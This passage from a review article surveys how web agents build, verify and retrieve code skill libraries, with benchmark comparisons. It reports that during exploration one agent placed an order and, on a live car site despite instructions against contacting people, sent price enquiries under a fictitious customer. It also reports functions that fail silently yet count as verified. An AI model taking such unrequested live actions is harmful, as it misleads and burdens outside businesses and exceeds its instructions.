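The largest gain on the two harder benchmarks was 8.5 points, for Llama on WebArena-Lite. Feng and colleagues started that run from a model already trained with WebRL, so the gain measures what SCOPE adds to WebRL. The Qwen result on the same benchmark is easier to interpret because SCOPE and RFT had the same number of attempts and each used roughly 25,000 model calls. SCOPE scored 5.1 points higher, a difference of about seven of the 134 test tasks.

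*Back to Basics* (2026) gives some independent support for practising short skills. It trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,100 short trajectories, each for a particular interaction skill. The model's success rate on new single-skill tasks rose by 24.9 points, and this training worked better on four benchmarks than the same amount of training on whole tasks.

### Side effects on live sites

An agent exploring a site can take actions that have consequences. While learning `express_checkout` in the WebArena shop, SkillWeaver's agent placed an order, recorded in the usage log as number 000000191. This was harmless on a test site, but in a real shop someone would have had to pay for the order.

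For live sites, Zheng and colleagues added instructions to avoid creating accounts or contacting people. Even so, one function from Cars.com, `request_quote_for_multiple_listings`, enters a name and email address and requests price quotes for up to five cars. According to its usage log, it had done so successfully. If the log is correct, car dealers received enquiries from a fictitious customer.

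A stricter approach is to limit which actions the agent can take. *WebOperator* (2025) separates safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from destructive ones, such as submitting a form, which make lasting changes that may be impossible to undo. An explorer that takes only safe actions could learn to search and navigate, but it could not practise completing a post, order or edit. *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark on live sites, lets agents go almost to the end of a task and blocks the final request before it reaches the server. People have to identify that request for each task beforehand, which is impossible when the agent invents its own tasks. SCOPE's method would also resubmit a form whenever it replayed a chain of skills that includes submitting one.

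The other obstacle is the effort that exploration takes. Zheng and colleagues explored only four live sites with SkillWeaver, and gave cost as a reason. At 160 iterations per site, exploring all 136 sites in Online-Mind2Web would have taken 21,760 iterations. Wang and colleagues consider such exploration infeasible for live services. That seems too strong, since SkillWeaver did explore four, but it is fair for large numbers of sites.

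Mapping a site is less work than practising on it. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes a crawler that follows links to a fixed depth and records pages and hidden menus without using a language model. *ActionEngine* (2026) adds an explanation of what each element does and treats pages with the same layout as one, so a forum with thousands of posts needs only one entry for its post page. Such maps help an agent get to the right page, but the agent still has to work out the steps to take there.

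### Learning from test tasks

An agent that learns from its users' tasks avoids wasted practice, because every skill comes from something a person wanted. *SkillAny* (2026) describes the usual test of such agents, in which the skill library starts empty. After each task, the agent adds any skills it extracted, and it can use the whole library on the next task.

In *WebXSkill*, Wang and colleagues warn that taking skills from test tasks risks leaking the evaluation into the library. In WebArena, for example, each template produces more than three tasks on average, so a function from the first task may fit the next two almost exactly. This doesn't invalidate the scores, because a real user may well make similar requests repeatedly, and the agent does not see the reference answers in this setup. But the scores measure improvement on a stream of similar tasks, so they are weak evidence that the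 agent's skills would help with different ones. It is also unfair to compare these scores directly with those of agents that explored without seeing the tasks.

SCOPE trains and tests on different tasks from the same websites. During training, it uses some of the benchmark's answer-checking information, such as the address of the page where a task should end, to judge the agent's progress. When Feng and colleagues repeated one WebArena run without this information, the success rate fell only from 53.6% to 52.7%.

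Using existing recordings avoids the side effects of new exploration. It also avoids the leakage if the developer selects the recordings carefully. Wang and colleagues, for example, excluded every trajectory that came from their test benchmarks. Recordings of people also raise a privacy problem because they can contain passwords or payment details, so BrowserBC's rules exclude such values from the stored procedures. The rules also exclude any answers that only the scoring program should know.

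Existing recordings may cover any one site only thinly. According to *AutoSurfer* (2026), the Explorer collection has 94,000 trajectories but fewer than two per website on average. That could be enough to learn how search boxes usually work, but hardly enough to learn what a particular site offers.

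## How a new skill is checked before it is stored

A successful trajectory shows that a sequence of actions worked once, but a stored program has to work again with other inputs. The trajectory may contain unnecessary steps, such as opening the wrong menu and going back, and a program that copies them will repeat them on every call. It may also contain values that fit only the original task, or the judge may have wrongly marked a failed run as successful. Many systems therefore test a new function before adding it to the library, though they differ in what counts as passing.

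Fixed values are easy to miss because they are correct for the task they came from. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) examined functions from agent skill induction (ASI), the method from Wang and colleagues' *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*. One stored function, `fill_refund_request_form`, always enters the complaint "It broke after just three days of use", whatever the customer's reason.

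### How often the judge is wrong

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with labels from six experts on 1,302 web-agent runs. The main measure was precision, the share of approved runs that had succeeded. No judge exceeded 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge approved had failed.

Newer judges are stricter. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language model judges reached a precision of 77% to 89% on labels from the same benchmark, but they approved only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. This is probably a good trade-off for a skill library, because rejecting a successful run loses one possible skill, while approving a failed run can put a faulty function into many later tasks. The judges were much worse at spotting unnecessary actions with possible side effects, so they offer little protection against accidental steps.

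Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a 2024 system that stores written procedures, relies on the judge's verdict alone. On the WebArena shop, Hajimiri and colleagues found that about half of the runs from which AWM took procedures had failed according to WebArena's scoring script. On the forum, the share was 11% with Gemini 3 Flash and 19% with GPT-5.4-mini. The true shares are probably lower, since in Lù and colleagues' data the benchmarks' scripts passed only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful.

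A function can be useful even when the verdict on its task was wrong. An agent may find the right page and then misread it, but the steps for reaching the page are still worth keeping. For *WebXSkill*, Wang and colleagues deliberately extracted skills from failed trajectories as well as successful ones. The verdict on the whole task is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of a function, so it makes sense to test the function itself.

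### SkillWeaver's tests and repairs

SkillWeaver scans for common mistakes with static analysis, which examines code without running it. While the agent practises, the framework rejects code that contains type errors or DOM selectors. According to the instructions given to GPT-4o, finished functions are checked for internal ID numbers among their arguments. Even so, `identify_pill` entered the library with its class-name selector.

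The next stage, which Zheng and colleagues call skill honing, runs the function in the browser. If the function needs only the open page, the framework calls it directly. If it takes other arguments, GPT-4o generates suitable values as test cases. When the call raises an error, the agent sees the error message and can rewrite the function.

In a GitLab example from Zheng and colleagues, the function `delete_merged_branches` opens a project's branch list, clicks "Delete merged branches" and types "delete" into a confirmation box. The first version identified the box only as "the textbox", but the page also had a search box, so Playwright found two matches and stopped. The agent completed the task by selecting the text box inside the confirmation dialog, then made the same change in the stored function. Static analysis would have had trouble finding the fault, because the code was valid and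 the fault depended on what else was on the page.

However, SkillWeaver counted a function as verified if a call produced no error, and some faulty functions met that standard. One of them, for the shop's administration pages, works roughly like this:

```
update_product_quantity(page, product_name, new_quantity):
    open the product's edit page
    if there is no "Advanced Inventory" button: print a message and stop
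    click the button
    if there is no quantity field: print a message and stop
    enter the new quantity
    (the same checks for the "Done" and "Save" buttons)
```

GPT-4o added the conditions after an earlier call failed because the agent had misused the function and the expected elements were missing. A call on the wrong page now ends without raising an error or changing the quantity. SkillWeaver's instructions prohibit catching an error merely to print it, but these conditions have much the same effect.

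Made-up arguments cause problems when a function needs real data. SkillWeaver's agent could not verify a skill for adding a collaborator to a GitLab project because it had no real users' email addresses to test with. The usage log for `apply_discount_code`, a function for the shop, records only an attempt with the invalid code DISCOUNT10. Such a test can show that the function enters a code, but not that a valid code lowers the price. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) makes the same criticism of SkillWeaver's tests in general, noting that a function may pass simply by not failing immediately.

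### How ASI replays a task

ASI tests whether the new functions help the agent complete the task they came from. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a task on the shop's administration pages, which is to count the reviews that mention the word "satisfied". The agent opens the reviews, searches for the word and answers "2". If the judge approves the run, ASI proceeds as follows:

1. It cleans the trajectory by removing actions that caused errors. A language model also shortens the agent's reasoning at each step to one sentence, which reduces it from 87.9 to 13.4 tokens on average.
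2. The model writes one or more short functions. The instructions ask for two to five steps per function and rule out code that catches errors. Here it writes `open_marketing_reviews` and `search_reviews`. The second takes the numbers of the search box and search button and the word to look for.
3. The model rewrites the trajectory so that it calls the new functions wherever they can replace the original actions.
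4. ASI cuts off any primitive actions after the last function call.
5. It gives the agent the same task again, runs the shortened trajectory, and lets the agent finish from there within the usual step limit.

| Original trajectory | Rewritten | Run in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Marketing", click "All Reviews" | `open_marketing_reviews()` | `open_marketing_reviews()` |
| Type "satisfied", click "Search" | `search_reviews(..., 'satisfied')` | `search_reviews(..., 'satisfied')` |
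| Send the answer "2" | Send the answer "2" | (the agent must find the answer) |

The cut in step 4 makes the agent read the number of reviews from whatever page the functions have opened. Without it, the test would always send the correct answer, even if both functions did nothing. Wang and colleagues run the functions first because an agent that was just given the task again might not use them.

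ASI stores the functions only if the new run meets three conditions:

- The judge decides that the run completed the task.
- The run calls at least one of the new functions.
- Every function call changes the page.

If the run passes, ASI adds only the functions that the run called. ASI's conditions are stricter than SkillWeaver's, but the third alone would not exclude `update_product_quantity`, because that function opens the product's page before it stops. The judge would have to detect that the quantity had not changed.

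### When the agent rescues a broken function

The judge assesses the whole run, including the actions the agent takes after the functions finish. A function that clicks one link correctly and then fails has still changed the page. If the agent then completes the task with ordinary clicks, all three conditions hold and the broken function enters the library.

Hajimiri and colleagues measured how often this happened when they ran ASI with newer models. The table gives the share of tests in which a new function failed before the agent's second action, and the share of those failures that the judge still approved. All figures are averages over three runs.

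| WebArena site | Gemini 3 Flash: function failed | Approved anyway | GPT-5.4-mini: function failed | Approved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 33% | 69% | 72% | 54% |
| Forum | 30% | 59% | 49% | 46% |
| Shop administration | 10% | 63% | 44% | 47% |

On the shop with GPT-5.4-mini, ASI stored functions despite an immediate failure in about 17 of 44 tests per run. A common cause of the failures was that element numbers changed when the page reloaded for the test. Functions like `search_reviews` are especially prone to this because they take element numbers as arguments, and the caller may not yet be able to see the element.

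A simple remedy would be to reject any function that raises an error during the test. This would also reject functions that failed only because the call contained an outdated number, but a function that fails whenever the page reloads is of little use in later tasks.

### ASI's results on WebArena

Wang and colleagues tested ASI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the judge and the author of the functions. The table compares ASI's success rates with those of AWM and the same agent without skills.

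| WebArena tasks | No skills | AWM (written procedures) | ASI (code skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 32.6% | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| Shop administration | 36.8% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Forum | 36.8% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| GitLab | 26.1% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
| Map | 38.5% | 39.4% | 43.1% |
| Several sites | 20.8% | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| All 812 tasks | 32.7% | 36.3% | 40.4% |

ASI had the highest score on each of the five sites. Its largest gain over the agent without skills was 17.9 points, on the forum, but AWM achieved most of that gain too. ASI beat AWM most clearly on the shop and its administration pages, by about 5 points each.

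Wang and colleagues attribute ASI's advantage over AWM mainly to verification. The two methods had similar numbers of approved runs to work from, 70 for AWM and 58 for ASI. ASI's programs passed verification in 15.6% of turns, while AWM added new procedures in 31.4%, so ASI did better with fewer additions. This comparison cannot separate the effect of verification from that of storing skills as code. A further experiment on the shop suggests that verification helped, since written procedures made from verified programs gave a success rate of 39.0%, compared with 32.6% for unverified ones.

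ASI's gain over an agent without skills may not carry over to newer models. Hajimiri and colleagues ran both agents with Gemini 3 Flash on every site except the map, with a limit of ten steps per task. Weighted by the number of tasks, their results average 41.0% for ASI and 41.4% for the agent without skills. ASI was about 4 points ahead on the administration pages, where new functions failed their tests least often. It was slightly behind on the shop and the forum, where they failed more often, and about 4 points behind on GitLab, which has no failure figures. These results are consistent with ASI helping only when its functions are reliable, but three sites with failure figures are too few to establish a link.

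### What happens without verification

*WebXSkill* provides the most direct evidence that checking matters. Wang and colleagues ran every skill in a test environment and discarded those that failed to run. When they removed this check in an experiment with GPT-5 on 154 WebArena tasks, the success rate fell from 69.5% to 55.2%, a loss of 22 tasks and the largest drop from removing any single component. The same agent scored 59.7% with no skills, so the unchecked library was apparently worse than having no library.

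The agent did not avoid the faulty skills. Without the check, it called at least one skill in 74.0% of tasks, up slightly from 70.8% with the check. Among the tasks it failed, this share rose from 63.8% to 75.4%. GPT-5 evidently could tell little from a skill's description about whether the skill worked.

Half of the lost tasks were on the shop, where the success rate fell by 25 points, compared with less than 6 on the administration pages. In later use, the checked skills were most reliable on the shop, where they ran without an error 96% of the time, and least reliable on the administration pages, where they did so 52% of the time. The 52% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the failing skills ended with an unnecessary click meant to close a menu, and the agent still completed 80% of the affected tasks. Across all sites, the checked skills ran successfully about 77%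 of the time.

Checking new skills seems to bring a similar benefit outside web tasks. Li cites CoEvoSkills, a system for general-purpose agents, whose score on SkillsBench fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when its developers removed the model that tests new skills. Li concludes that some verification is usually much better than none, but does not claim that more verification always helps.

### One task, one page, one day

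ASI's replay uses the same task as the original run, so it cannot reveal a value that is correct only for that task. `fill_refund_request_form` would pass because its fixed complaint is what the original customer wanted to say. SkillWeaver varies the arguments but checks only for errors. A better test would call the function with new arguments and check the result. Jiang and colleagues propose something close to this, modelled on continuous integration, the practice of automatically testing every change to software. New skills would have to work on a separate set of tasks before entering the library. For a website, someone would first have to write those tasks and a way of scoring them.

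ASI's replays, like SCOPE's, can submit the same form twice. Other tasks can't be repeated. For example, after `delete_merged_branches` succeeds, the project has no merged branches left to test it on.

A stronger judge would not solve all of these problems. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that the judge usually receives the agent's own account of the run and at most the final page. It can't tell whether the agent visited the page it cites as the source of a number. Giving the judge every page would take hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task on a site with long pages, which could cost more than the run. ASI also uses the same judge for the original run and the replay, so a mistake in the first verdict may well recur in the second.

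Tests written by a model have similar weaknesses. *OpenSkill* (2026), which concerns general-purpose agents, compares such tests with a benchmark's real ones. In 25 of the 33 cases where the two disagreed, the skill passed the model's tests but failed the real ones. The model's tests mainly covered output format and boundary cases, and missed errors in the underlying computation.

Some checks need no judgment from a model. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a condition to each step of a skill. For instance, after the agent types in a field, the field must contain the right value, and after it clicks, the page must change in the expected way. If a condition fails, a program reports the step and the type of error, and the system repairs only that part of the skill. A condition on the quantity field would have exposed the fault in `update_product_quantity`. But every step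 can meet its condition while the agent is editing the wrong product, so the final result still needs a separate check.

Even a perfect test can't protect a skill against later changes to a website's interface. In robotics, *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a library that keeps rating its skills after storing them. A new skill counts as experimental until the robot has used it at least three times with a success rate of 50% or more. The library hides a skill by default if it has a success rate of 20% or less after ten or more uses. A web agent could keep similar counts, though on a live site it would usually need a model to judge which uses had succeeded.

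## How an agent finds and calls a stored skill

A tested function helps only if the agent calls it on the right page with the right arguments. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* distinguishes retrieval, which narrows a large library to a few candidates, from selection, which decides what to run. Unlike a document search, choosing a skill can't rely on relevance alone, because a relevant function is no use if the current page lacks the button it clicks.

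### One call from start to finish

In *WebXSkill*, Wang and colleagues show GPT-5 working on WebArena's forum, where it has to announce a virtual Harry Potter meetup in the books section. A call in their framework has five stages:

1. Selecting candidates: the framework looks up the page's address and retrieves up to 20 skills stored for pages of that kind.
2. Checking the page: it drops skills whose buttons or fields are missing from the page.
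3. Filling in arguments: the remaining skills join the agent's list of actions, each with its description, steps and arguments. Here the agent picks `submit_text_post_with_forum_selection` and supplies a title, a text and the forum's name.
4. Running: the framework opens the form, selects the forum, fills in the fields and submits the post, with no model calls in between.
5. Observing: the agent sees the new post on the page and reports that it has finished.

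The first call failed because the agent formatted the arguments incorrectly, but the second worked. The task still took three steps, while Wang and colleagues estimate that doing it by hand would take eight to ten. If a skill fails, the agent is instructed to continue with primitive actions and not repeat the same call.

SkillWeaver handles the first two stages differently. GPT-4o receives the task and the list of functions, and must state whether each would be useful. The selection module also removes functions whose preconditions do not hold. The agent then sees the name, arguments and docstring of each remaining function, but not its code.

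### Missed functions and wrong arguments

Zheng and colleagues describe two typical errors in SkillWeaver, both with examples from the recipe site Cookpad. In the first, the agent overlooks a suitable function. Asked to save a hamburger recipe, it never called `search_recipes_by_cuisine_type('hamburger')`, which should have been its first step. In the second, the agent finds the right function but gives it a wrong argument. Asked for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it called `search_recipes_by_ingredients` with the search term "chocolate chip, -nuts" and got no results. They give "chocolate chip without nuts" as the correct term.

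They attribute both errors to the model, but the library seems partly to blame. A hamburger is not a cuisine, and the function's docstring gives examples such as Italian and Korean. But the printed code of the two functions is identical apart from the argument's name. Both type text into the same search box and submit it, so a single function called `search_recipes` would have been easier to find. In the second case, the docstring specifies a comma-separated list, which the agent supplied. The minus sign excludes a word on many search engines, but evidently not on Cookpad, and the docstring doesn't mention this.

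Agents in newer systems also often overlook stored skills. Wang and colleagues inspected all the WebArena tasks that GPT-5 failed with access to *WebXSkill*'s skills, and found that it had called no skill in 36% of them. Some of these tasks may have had no suitable skill, so this figure is an upper limit on how often the agent overlooked one.

How often an agent calls its functions also depends on the framework. In SkillWeaver's own framework, agents called at least one function in 79% of WebArena tasks, according to Lou and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues moved the same functions into their framework, GPT-5 called one in only 37.7% of their 154 tasks. SkillWeaver's instructions require the agent to use a stored function whenever one matches the intended action, while *WebXSkill*'s only recommend it. The retrieval methods and task lists also differ, so the instructions may not fully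 explain the gap. A high usage rate is not in itself a sign of success. GPT-5 completed 59.7% of the tasks in the framework where it called functions less often, compared with 37.4% of Lou and colleagues' larger task list in SkillWeaver's own.

### Retrieving skills by page

*WebXSkill* stores each skill under a URL pattern, in which an asterisk stands for any part of the address that varies. The pattern `gitlab/*/*/-/issues/*`, for example, covers the page of any issue in any GitLab project. If several patterns match the current address, the framework merges their skills and gives priority to the most specific pattern. The library has more than 100 skills per site, but each pattern has about four on average.

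Wang and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives, using the same 591 skills, GPT-5 and 154 WebArena tasks:

| Retrieval method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Search of the whole library (flat library) | 59.1% |
| Matching by page structure | 65.6% |
| URL patterns, then a check for the required elements | 69.5% |

Without any skills, the agent completed 59.7% of the tasks, so the flat library did not help, even though every skill in it had passed a test. With URL patterns, the agent completed 16 more tasks than with the flat library. It also called skills in 70.8% of tasks instead of 56.5%, and needed 9.3 steps on average instead of 10.9. URL patterns led to only six more completed tasks than matching by page structure, a difference that could be due to chance. The main benefit therefore seems to come from taking the page into account at all.

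*DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) labels each skill with the kind of page and the kind of task it suits. Its agent completed 52.8% of WebArena tasks, 7.3 percentage points more than without skills. DRIVE also gives the agent written advice on avoiding earlier reasoning errors, so this gain does not measure the effect of retrieval alone.

### SkillAny: new candidates at every step

An agent often cannot tell from a user's request which routines the task will require. In *Online Skill Learning for Web Agents via State-Grounded Dynamic Retrieval*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore have their agent search its library again before every action. They first called the system SGDR, after the retrieval method in the title, and now call it SkillAny.

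SkillAny needs skills that can start in the middle of a task. After each run that the judge approves, it extracts every sequence of two to five consecutive steps. A six-step run yields 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 overlapping pieces. A language model decides which pieces would be useful in other tasks and turns each of those into a function with a one-sentence description. SkillAny then tests each function by replaying the original task with it, much as ASI does. On average, a run produced 25.4 pieces, of which 8.8 passed the model's review and 4.3 also passed the replay.

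One resulting function, `submit_driving_directions_form`, fills in a start and a destination on the map site and clicks "Go". Like ASI's functions, it takes the numbers of the page elements as arguments. The instructions therefore rule out any function that needs the number of an element the agent can't see yet. One example that Li and colleagues print appears to break this rule. It searches the shop for a product and adds the first result to the wish list, but the caller must supply the wish-list button's number before the search has produced any results. The replay may not have exposed the problem because the recording already contained the number.

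To choose candidates, a language model first summarises what the agent can do on the current page. SkillAny computes embeddings of the task *g*, the page summary *r* and each skill's description *d*, and scores the skill by its similarity to both:

score = *α* · sim(*g*, *d*) + (1 − *α*) · sim(*r*, *d*), with *α* = 0.5

The 20 skills with the highest scores go on to a second round. Because the windows overlap, many of the 20 may be near-duplicates, so SkillAny picks five of them one at a time. Each time, it takes the skill with the highest value of

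0.7 · score − 0.3 · (similarity to the closest skill already picked)

Suppose one candidate has a score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.95 to a skill already on the list, while another has a score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4. After the penalty for similarity, the first scores 0.135 and the second 0.23, so the second is picked although it is less relevant. The agent sees the five skills for one step and can call one of them or use a primitive action.

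Li and colleagues tested SkillAny on the 764 single-site tasks in WebArena, and every method started with an empty library. Contextual Experience Replay (CER) retrieves notes on relevant past experience.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 28.3% | 16.5% |
| AWM (written procedures) | 27.8% | 15.7% |
| ASI (code skills) | 33.0% | 20.8% |
| CER | 33.9% | 22.1% |
| SkillAny | 37.5% | 24.3% |

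With GPT-4.1, SkillAny beat CER by 3.6 points, or about 27 tasks. It was ahead on every site except GitLab, where CER scored 37.1% and SkillAny 34.2%. The extra page summaries made SkillAny slower than the other methods.

### How much the timing matters

Li and colleagues varied the length of the skills and the timing of retrieval separately, using GPT-4.1 on three sites.

| Skills | Retrieval | Shop | Forum | Map |
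|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | Once, at the start | 30.8% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| Whole trajectories | At every step | 31.6% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Two to five steps | Once, at the start | 27.4% | 32.5% | 28.5% |
| Two to five steps | At every step | 34.6% | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Single actions | At every step | 29.5% | 24.7% | 25.4% |

Short skills did worse than whole trajectories when the agent received them only once, and better when it received new ones at every step. This may be because a routine for the middle of a task is hard to identify from the initial request. However, only the runs with retrieval at every step included the second round, which removes near-duplicates. Without that round, short skills retrieved at every step scored 31.1% on the shop, 31.4% on the forum and 30.8% on the map. The forum score is lower than with a single retrieval, so a good part of the gain came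 from variety among the candidates rather than timing.

SkillAny had its highest success rate on the three sites when it ranked skills by both the page summary and the task. Ranking by the page summary alone lowered the rate by 3 to 6 points, and ranking by the task alone lowered it slightly less.

In one GitLab task, the agent had to set the homepage address on a user's profile, and the library contained a function for that. But the agent was on a list of projects, so SkillAny retrieved functions for browsing projects, none of which led to the profile page. *WebXSkill*'s URL patterns could cause the same problem, since they also favour skills for the current page over skills for the page the agent needs to reach. In another GitLab task, the agent had to count a user's commits in a certain period. It called `filter_commits_by_author`, which ignores dates, and then scrolled through the results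 until it ran out of steps.

Retrieving skills at every step can also fail to account for what the agent has already done. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking*, give the example of an agent booking a trip. A skill for looking up a passport number is useful until the agent has the number, but it may keep matching the context afterwards. They compared retrieving once with retrieving again during the task on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps that agents operate through code. With a single retrieval, the top three skills included one that suited the current stage in 11.5% of cases. Retrieving again raised this to 38.5%. Task completion rose by 2.9 and 5.6 points on the two easier levels but fell by 2.1 points on the hardest.

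Adding the full history to the search query lowered the 38.5% to 34.6%. A short record of the goal, the interfaces already used and the failures so far reduced both repeated work and actions that conflicted with earlier ones. JitSkill, which Lin and colleagues built on this idea, scored higher than SkillAny's and *WebXSkill*'s methods on three benchmarks. Neither of those two methods consistently beat the other. The benchmarks have no web pages, though, so they can't test the URL patterns that seem to be *WebXSkill*'s main strength.

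### A controlled comparison of three libraries

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own systems. Lou and colleagues instead tested three systems built by others, SkillWeaver, WALT and Hybrid-Agent. They ran each system with and without its stored functions, keeping the framework, model and tasks the same. The tests covered five backbone models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Mistral Large 3.1) and two benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena. They first checked that they could roughly reproduce the published scores, and their main experiments used the libraries that the original developers had released.

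Unlike the human-made interfaces, the generated functions mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. Lou and colleagues then examined the libraries to find out why.

Lou and colleagues sorted the functions into three levels of complexity, using GPT-4.1 for those from SkillWeaver and WALT. Opening a page is low complexity, searching for a product is medium, and searching for a product and marking it as on sale is high. GPT-4.1's instructions defined a high-complexity function as one with more than about eight steps, or with complex logic such as loops and conditions. Lou and colleagues conclude that SkillWeaver's many complex functions do too much, which ties them to one task and one state of the page and helps explain why so many went unused. In some runs, the agent called an overly specific function incorrectly and then needed more steps to recover from the error or adjust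 the arguments.

A function can be rated "high complexity", however, without involving many clicks. Wang and colleagues counted the operations that act on the page, such as clicking and typing, and found an average of 1.6 per function for SkillWeaver, 4.5 for WALT and 3.8 for their own skills. More than 60% of SkillWeaver's functions retrieve information. One of these, `extract_product_data`, which Lou and colleagues print, opens the shop's product list and loops through the table, copying eleven fields from each row. It involves no clicks, but the loop puts it in the top category. Many of SkillWeaver's functions may therefore be too specific without being long.

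Unused functions are also common in libraries that work well. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 called 8.2% of SkillWeaver's functions, 22.0% of WALT's and 12.9% of *WebXSkill*'s. WALT has only about eight functions per site, so its share amounts to fewer than two per site, compared with about 15 for *WebXSkill*. Unused functions do little harm if the retrieval method keeps them from distracting the agent, but building them still costs money.

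### Do several calls make failure more likely?

Lou and colleagues also grouped the WebArena tasks by how many different functions the agent called. The table gives the success rate in each group, with the group's share of all tasks in brackets.

| Different functions called | SkillWeaver | WALT | Hybrid-Agent (human-made) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% (21%) | 56.3% (45%) | 39.0% (11%) |
| One | 39.2% (54%) | 43.6% (37%) | 50.3% (37%) |
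| Two or more | 27.5% (25%) | 32.1% (18%) | 41.2% (52%) |

With SkillWeaver, agents succeeded in 42.1% of the tasks in which they called no function and 27.5% of those in which they called two or more. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that generated functions combine poorly. They report that agents combined the human-made interfaces more often and more successfully.

This is only a correlation, because the agents decided how many functions to call. A harder task may require more functions, and an agent that is already failing may try a second one. The human-made interfaces are reliable, yet success with them still fell by 9.1 points between tasks with one function and tasks with several, compared with 11.7 points for SkillWeaver and 11.5 for WALT. If task difficulty has a similar effect in all three systems, it could explain most of the drop for SkillWeaver and WALT, leaving only two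 or three points to attribute to poor combination of functions.

The success rates for tasks with no calls are just as hard to interpret. With WALT, this group probably includes many easy tasks that the agent could solve by clicking. With Hybrid-Agent, it is the few tasks where the agent found no suitable interface among an average of 437 per site. A proper test would give an agent the same tasks twice and limit it to one function in one run.

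### Short functions and the agent's judgement

Lou and colleagues advise developers to store only operations that run the same way every time, such as submitting a search or applying a filter. The agent should handle anything that depends on what the page shows, such as deciding which result fits the request. A function does not have to complete a task on its own, but together the functions should cover what users commonly want to do on the site.

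The study did not test this advice by shortening a library's functions and rerunning the tasks. The best available evidence on length is Li and colleagues' comparison, in which functions of two to five steps outperformed both single actions and whole trajectories. They beat single actions by 5 to 11 points, and whole trajectories by 3 points on the shopping site but only about 1 point on the other two sites. This suggests that functions can be too short as well as too long.

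Because the agent makes the judgement, it still faces much of the difficulty. In 38% of the tasks that GPT-5 failed with *WebXSkill*, the stored skills had run correctly and the agent went wrong afterwards. The most common mistake across all the failures was to complete the right steps and then report the wrong answer.

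## Why stored code breaks when a website changes

A stored function can be correct, well tested and suitable for the task, and still fail because the page has changed since an agent wrote the code. Software testers had this problem long before web agents existed. They often record clicks and entries in a web application and replay them after every update, and many recordings stop working even though the application still works. Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella investigated the causes in 2016. According to the summary of this line of research in *SkillShift-Bench*, recordings break mostly because selectors no longer match or the page structure has changed, and less often because a feature has been removed.

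Like a recorded test, a code skill can break when a website changes. A skill can also fail because the agent, rather than a tester, decides when to run it, and the agent may call an intact function on a page where the function no longer applies.

### Errors and silent mistakes

Suppose an agent has stored a function that searches a shop, opens the first result and adds it to the cart. The function can fail in at least five ways.

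| What happens | Example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| An element has a new name or place | The "Search" button now reads "Find" | Error, because nothing matches the selector |
| Several elements match | The page has a second button labelled "Search" | Error in a strict program, possibly a wrong click in a lenient one |
| An element's number expires | The page reloads and the search box gets a new number | Error, or an action on whichever element now has the old number |
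| A pop-up covers the page | A cookie notice appears | Clicks have no effect and time out |
| The page flow changes | The shop now asks for a size first | Often no error, but an empty cart |

An error is usually less harmful than a silent mistake, because the agent sees the message and can finish the task with primitive actions. Playwright helps by raising an error instead of clicking when a selector is ambiguous. SkillWeaver's first version of `delete_merged_branches` stopped because the GitLab page had two text boxes. If Playwright had used the first match, the function might have typed "delete" into the search box and continued.

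Silent mistakes are harder to notice because the agent sees only the page where the function ends. SkillWeaver's `update_product_quantity` prints a message and stops when a button is missing, so a renamed button would cause a silent mistake. Attaching conditions to each step, as ContractSkill does, can expose some of these mistakes.

### Numbers that expire during a single run

Some functions can fail even when nobody has changed the site. ASI's `search_reviews` takes the element numbers of a search box and a search button as arguments, say 412 and 415. If the page reloads or rebuilds its search form after the function types a word into 412, the framework renumbers the elements. When the function then tries to click 415, that number may no longer exist or may belong to another element.

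An agent using primitive actions would look at the page after typing and read the button's new number. The function can't do this because the agent supplied both numbers before the first action. The function needs a selector so that it can find each element just before using it.

### Which selectors last

A selector can refer to an element's place, its attributes, or its role and label. An XPath expression often describes a place, such as the first button in the second form. It still works if the button's label changes, but it can point to the wrong button if the site's owner adds another form above. A DOM selector based on a class name still works if the element moves, but breaks if a redesign renames the classes. A role-and-label selector, such as "the button labelled Search", still works after either change, but fails if the owner rewords the label or adds a second button with the same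 label.

SkillWeaver mostly relies on roles and labels. Lou and colleagues report that WALT stores a DOM selector, an XPath and a hash for each element. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the element's properties. If one identifier stops matching, the program can try another. This helps most with small changes, because a full redesign may well invalidate all three. A fallback can also match the wrong element, in which case the program makes a mistake without raising an error.

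A long function is fragile even when each of its selectors is fairly durable. If each of eight steps has a 0.95 probability of surviving a site update, independently of the others, the whole function has a probability of 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.66, of surviving one update and 0.29 of surviving three. For a two-step function, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.74, which is another reason to prefer short functions.

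These probabilities are only illustrative, and the steps are unlikely to be independent. A redesign tends to change many elements at once, so a function's steps tend to survive or fail together. If they always did, all eight would survive with probability 0.95. But shared code makes the library as a whole more fragile. If many functions call the same routine for closing pop-ups, one changed button can break all of them.

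### SkillShift-Bench: the same tasks on an altered site

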